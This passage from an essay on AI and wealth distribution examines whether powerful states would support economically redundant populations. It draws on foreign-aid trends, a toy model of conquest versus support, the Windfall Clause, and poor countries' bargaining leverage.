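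Shulman makes a similar case using taxes. Governments already redistribute a large part of what their countries produce, in some places about half. If output grew a hundredfold and that share stayed the same, people would on average be about a hundred times richer even if they earned nothing. Redistribution might also do less harm to the economy than it does now. High taxes on wages and investment discourage people from working and investing, but a government could auction the right to use land, minerals and energy without discouraging their production.

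He thinks democracies would almost certainly share the wealth on these terms. He is much less confident that dictatorships would, for much the same reasons as Drago and Laine.

*Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that as countries grow richer, they spend more on people who work little or not at all. In developed countries, public spending on pensions, health care and other support rose from less than 10 per cent of national income in the early twentieth century to between 15 and 35 per cent today. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil calculate that if American output and tax revenue rose tenfold, the government could pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. They have a commercial reason to be optimistic, because they founded Mechanize, a start-up whose stated goal is to automate all work as soon as possible.

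Social spending has risen, and some of the increase is strong evidence that states will support people they do not need. Pensioners receive a large part of the money, although most of them will never work again. But they vote, and many of them paid into the system while they worked. Governments also had other reasons to spend. In Britain, many volunteers for the Boer War of 1899–1902 were too unhealthy to serve, and a few years later Parliament allowed local authorities to feed schoolchildren. We do not know how much spending would have risen if governments had needed no workers or soldiers.

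Barnett and colleagues reassure only citizens of rich democracies. They use Qatar as a model, with robots in place of its migrant workers, but do not explain who would be in the position of Qatari citizens when most people live in countries that own few robots. The $150,000 for each American adult would total about $40 trillion a year. The same sum shared among everyone on Earth would be about $5,000 each, several times the average income in the poorest countries.

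### What rich countries did with foreign aid

Foreign aid shows what governments give to people who cannot vote for them and earn them little. It has not followed the same path as domestic spending. Donor governments gave about half a per cent of their national income in the early 1960s, when they were much poorer. According to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026), they gave 0.26 per cent in 2025.

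Foreign aid came to $174.3 billion in 2025, 23.1 per cent less than in 2024 after inflation. This was the largest annual fall on record. The donors' economies grew by 1.7 per cent, so they could have afforded to give more. The United States cut its aid by 56.9 per cent, which accounted for three-quarters of the total drop, but 25 other donors also gave less.

Donors did not distribute the money according to need. Ukraine received $44.9 billion from the donors and the European Union's institutions, nearly half of it as loans meant to be repaid with income from frozen Russian assets. The least developed countries, which together have more than a billion people, received $28.1 billion, or about $24 per person. Ukraine matters to European security, so the value of its position, R in the accounting used here, is high.

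The OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near-term* (2026) forecasts that aid will fall by another 6.9 per cent in 2026 and reach 0.21 per cent of donors' income by 2028. If donors kept giving the same share of their income as in 2025, aid in 2028 would be 4.4 per cent higher than in 2025 instead of 9.9 per cent lower. The OECD describes the cuts as policy choices. Governments wanted the money for defence, deficit reduction and spending at home.

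Donors responded better to earlier crises, increasing aid by 38 per cent during the oil shocks of the 1970s and also raising it during the Covid-19 pandemic.

The Center for Global Development (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated how many people died as a result of the American cuts. It multiplied the dollars cut by the number of lives each dollar had been saving, assuming that health aid saves a life for every $3,457 and food and emergency aid saves one for every $17,837. On these assumptions, the fall in spending between 2023 and the 2025 financial year would cause about 510,000 deaths, or about a million if measured from 2024.

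The drop from 2024 was about $5.1 billion, or $15 for each American. These death tolls are uncertain because the cuts spared some of the most effective programmes and other governments made up a small part of the loss. Nigeria, for example, added $200 million to its health budget but may have lost about $500 million in American health aid. The researchers call any estimate guesswork until someone collects better data on the ground.

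*Impact of two decades of humanitarian and development assistance* (2026), a study in *The Lancet Global Health*, looked further ahead and included other donors. It compared aid and death rates across 93 countries from 2002 to 2021 and used the pattern to forecast the effect of cuts, according to CIDRAP's *Global aid cuts could lead to 23 million deaths by 2030*. The study projects 9.4 million extra deaths by 2030 (range 6.2 to 12.6 million) if aid keeps shrinking at the present rate, and 22.6 million if cuts are severe. ISGlobal, a health research institute in Barcelona that took part, considers the milder scenario closest to what is happening. The forecast could be too high if donors favoured countries whose health was already improving, because the study would then have attributed some of that improvement to aid.

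ABC News' *What to know about USAID* (2026), an Associated Press report, documents cases in Nepal, Myanmar, Nigeria and Somalia of people who died because the American government dissolved USAID, its aid agency. The government insists that nobody has died as a result. The Gates Foundation's *Three takeaways from the 2025 Goalkeepers Report* (2025) projected that deaths of children under five would rise in 2025 for the first time in a generation, to 4.8 million.

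American foreign aid shows that W, the value a power puts on people's welfare, was above zero for decades. According to ABC News, researchers credit USAID with preventing 91 million deaths in the first two decades of this century, when foreign assistance took about 1 per cent of the federal budget. But W fell sharply within a year of a change of government. There were few American voters who depended on the money and would fight for it, and protections for weak peoples had mostly held where such voters existed.

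The United States now prefers to give health aid directly to foreign governments in return for concessions, such as access to data that could help it detect outbreaks. This gives people in poor countries a little value to the United States as a source of that data.

### Running the numbers

Suppose a strong power faces a region where L is 10, R is 4, C is 8, D is 9, S is 3 and W is 0.5. I invented these figures to show how the result changes. As before, ruling yields L + R − C, taking only the place yields R − D, and supporting the people yields W − S. The power can also take the place and support the people somewhere else, which yields (R − D) + (W − S).

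| | Rule | Take the place | Leave alone | Support | Take and support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | **6** | −5 | 0 | −2.5 | −7.5 |
| L falls to 0 | −4 | −5 | **0** | −2.5 | −7.5 |
| C falls to 3 and D to 2 | 1 | **2** | 0 | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| S falls to 0.2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.3 | **2.3** |
| R is only 1 | −2 | −1 | 0 | **0.3** | −0.7 |

Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it. At first the power exploits the people. When their work becomes worthless, it leaves. When machines make force cheap, it returns to take the land. When machines also make food, housing and medicine cheap, it takes the land and supports the people elsewhere, as the United States did when it moved Native nations onto reservations and promised them rations. If the land is worth little, the people keep it and also receive support.

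In these sums, whether anyone feeds the people depends only on whether W is greater than S. If L is zero, whether they lose their land depends mainly on R and D. So even if Laine and Shulman are right that support will become cheap, that would not protect people's homes.

A modest penalty for removal would change the outcome in the fourth row, though. The power could also let the people stay, govern them and support them, which yields 1.3 (4 − 3 for ruling, plus 0.3 for support). Removing them yields only 1 more, so if a court, an ally or the power's own conscience added more than 1 to D, the power would let them stay.

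These calculations leave out the possibility that a power wanting minerals worth 4 could buy them from the local government. If taking the place costs 9, only buying makes sense, and the sellers could charge almost 4. If taking it costs 2, the power will not pay more than 2, because beyond that it would do better to use force. Cheaper force therefore makes weak countries poorer even if nobody attacks them. The payment may also reach only the people who control the government, as in Equatorial Guinea.

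The sums also leave out the dangers that neglected people can pose. Epidemics, refugees and armed groups can cross borders, so a strong power may support people for its own safety. The OECD expects health aid to the Democratic Republic of Congo and Uganda to fall by about half between 2024 and 2026, and notes that Ebola broke out in both countries in 2026. AI could weaken this reason for helping if it made borders easier to close and vaccines quicker to develop.

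Another gap is that W can change after the land has gone. In the fourth row, if W falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the power stops the support and keeps the land. Something similar happened to the Lakota. In 1877 the United States took the Black Hills from them and promised rations in return. In 1889 Congress cut the budget for their food, and by the following year many were hungry. The government, fearing a religious movement that had spread among them, sent in troops, who killed between 150 and 300 people at Wounded Knee in December 1890.

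Finally, the numbers are for one power acting alone. A rival might arm the people, offer them better terms, or seize the place first, and we cannot predict which from the table.

### Promises to share

Since W can collapse so quickly, some researchers have looked for ways to make sharing binding before the money arrives. The best-known proposal, the Windfall Clause, came from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute in 2020. An AI company that signed it would promise to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous, for example more than 1 per cent of the world's output. Signing would cost little at the time, since such profits would seem unlikely. The clause might also make the race to build AI safer, because a company that fell behind would still benefit a little from its rival's success and would have less reason to cut corners. The institute acknowledged that it had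 not settled what the clause should contain or how to put it into effect.

*Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause* reports the AI safety researcher's objection that a company earning $11 trillion a year could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the clause for just one year. That figure assumes the clause takes nearly all the profits. If it took a fifth, the company would owe $2.2 trillion and would gain by spending any smaller amount to escape. Even that limit is far more than any charity could spend on enforcing the clause.

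The law might not help the charity much either. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* explains the difficulty, which is clearest in English law. A court that awards damages covers only losses that the two sides could have foreseen when they made the contract, and the company could argue that its windfall was too speculative to foresee. Courts are also reluctant to enforce a promise if the other side gave nothing in return. The contract could address both problems by stating that a windfall is a real possibility and giving the company something in exchange. It could also include a request that the court order payment instead of damages.

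Another idea is to turn the promise into a security that investors can trade. Pension funds and banks would then own part of the claim and could afford good lawyers to enforce it. But they would enforce it for their own benefit, so people in poor countries would benefit only if somebody held a large share on their behalf.

All this assumes that a court could make the company keep its promise. A company whose profits exceeded 1 per cent of world output would be very important to its home country, whose government could tax the windfall before any of it went abroad. How much foreigners received would then depend on the same voters and politicians who decide on foreign aid. If one country or bloc outgrew the rest of the world, as Forethought thinks possible, no outsider could force it to pay.

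Machines give off heat, and a much larger world economy could eventually warm the planet dangerously even if it burned no fossil fuels. Shulman suggests that governments might share out the right to emit heat, partly by population. A poor country could then rent its quota to AI companies, and each of its people would be worth something simply because they were counted in the quota. By his figures, however, the planet could support about 1 million watts of energy use per person, hundreds of times the present average, so the quotas might be worth little until the economy had grown enormously. Countries have also never agreed on equal carbon quotas per person, though India and others have long argued for them.

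He also wants treaties to prevent a leading country from claiming resources in the oceans and in space that belong to no state. Governments have tried this for the deep seabed. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea calls its minerals the common heritage of mankind and provides for countries to share the benefits. The United States never ratified the convention, and in 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up American permits for mining the international seabed.

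Taxes on AI face a similar problem. A poor country could on its own impose the tax on AI use that Irwin, Wu and Barez propose, but its people buy little, so the tax would raise little. Taxing AI companies' worldwide profits would raise much more, but the countries where the companies are based would have to agree. In 2025, after American politicians threatened retaliatory taxes, the other members of the G7 agreed to exempt American companies from the main parts of a global minimum tax.

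Shulman argues that countries should ask for guarantees while they still have something to withhold. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and American export controls work much better with Dutch cooperation. He thinks Dutch politicians should want a treaty promising their country a share of the benefits, and experts who can check that American AI systems would keep to its terms. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, objected that the United States could swap in a different model once it was far ahead. Shulman accepted that this might be difficult to prevent and suggested that allies could build the systems jointly or receive the instructions for training their own copies. Few poor countries have enough engineers to do that.

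Some of them have minerals. The Democratic Republic of Congo mines about three-quarters of the world's cobalt, which is used in many batteries. It suspended exports in February 2025, and by the end of the year the price had roughly doubled. Congo could in principle ask for a lasting share of AI income in return for a steady supply. It would have to ask while buying cobalt is still much cheaper than seizing the mines, and before manufacturers learn to do without it.
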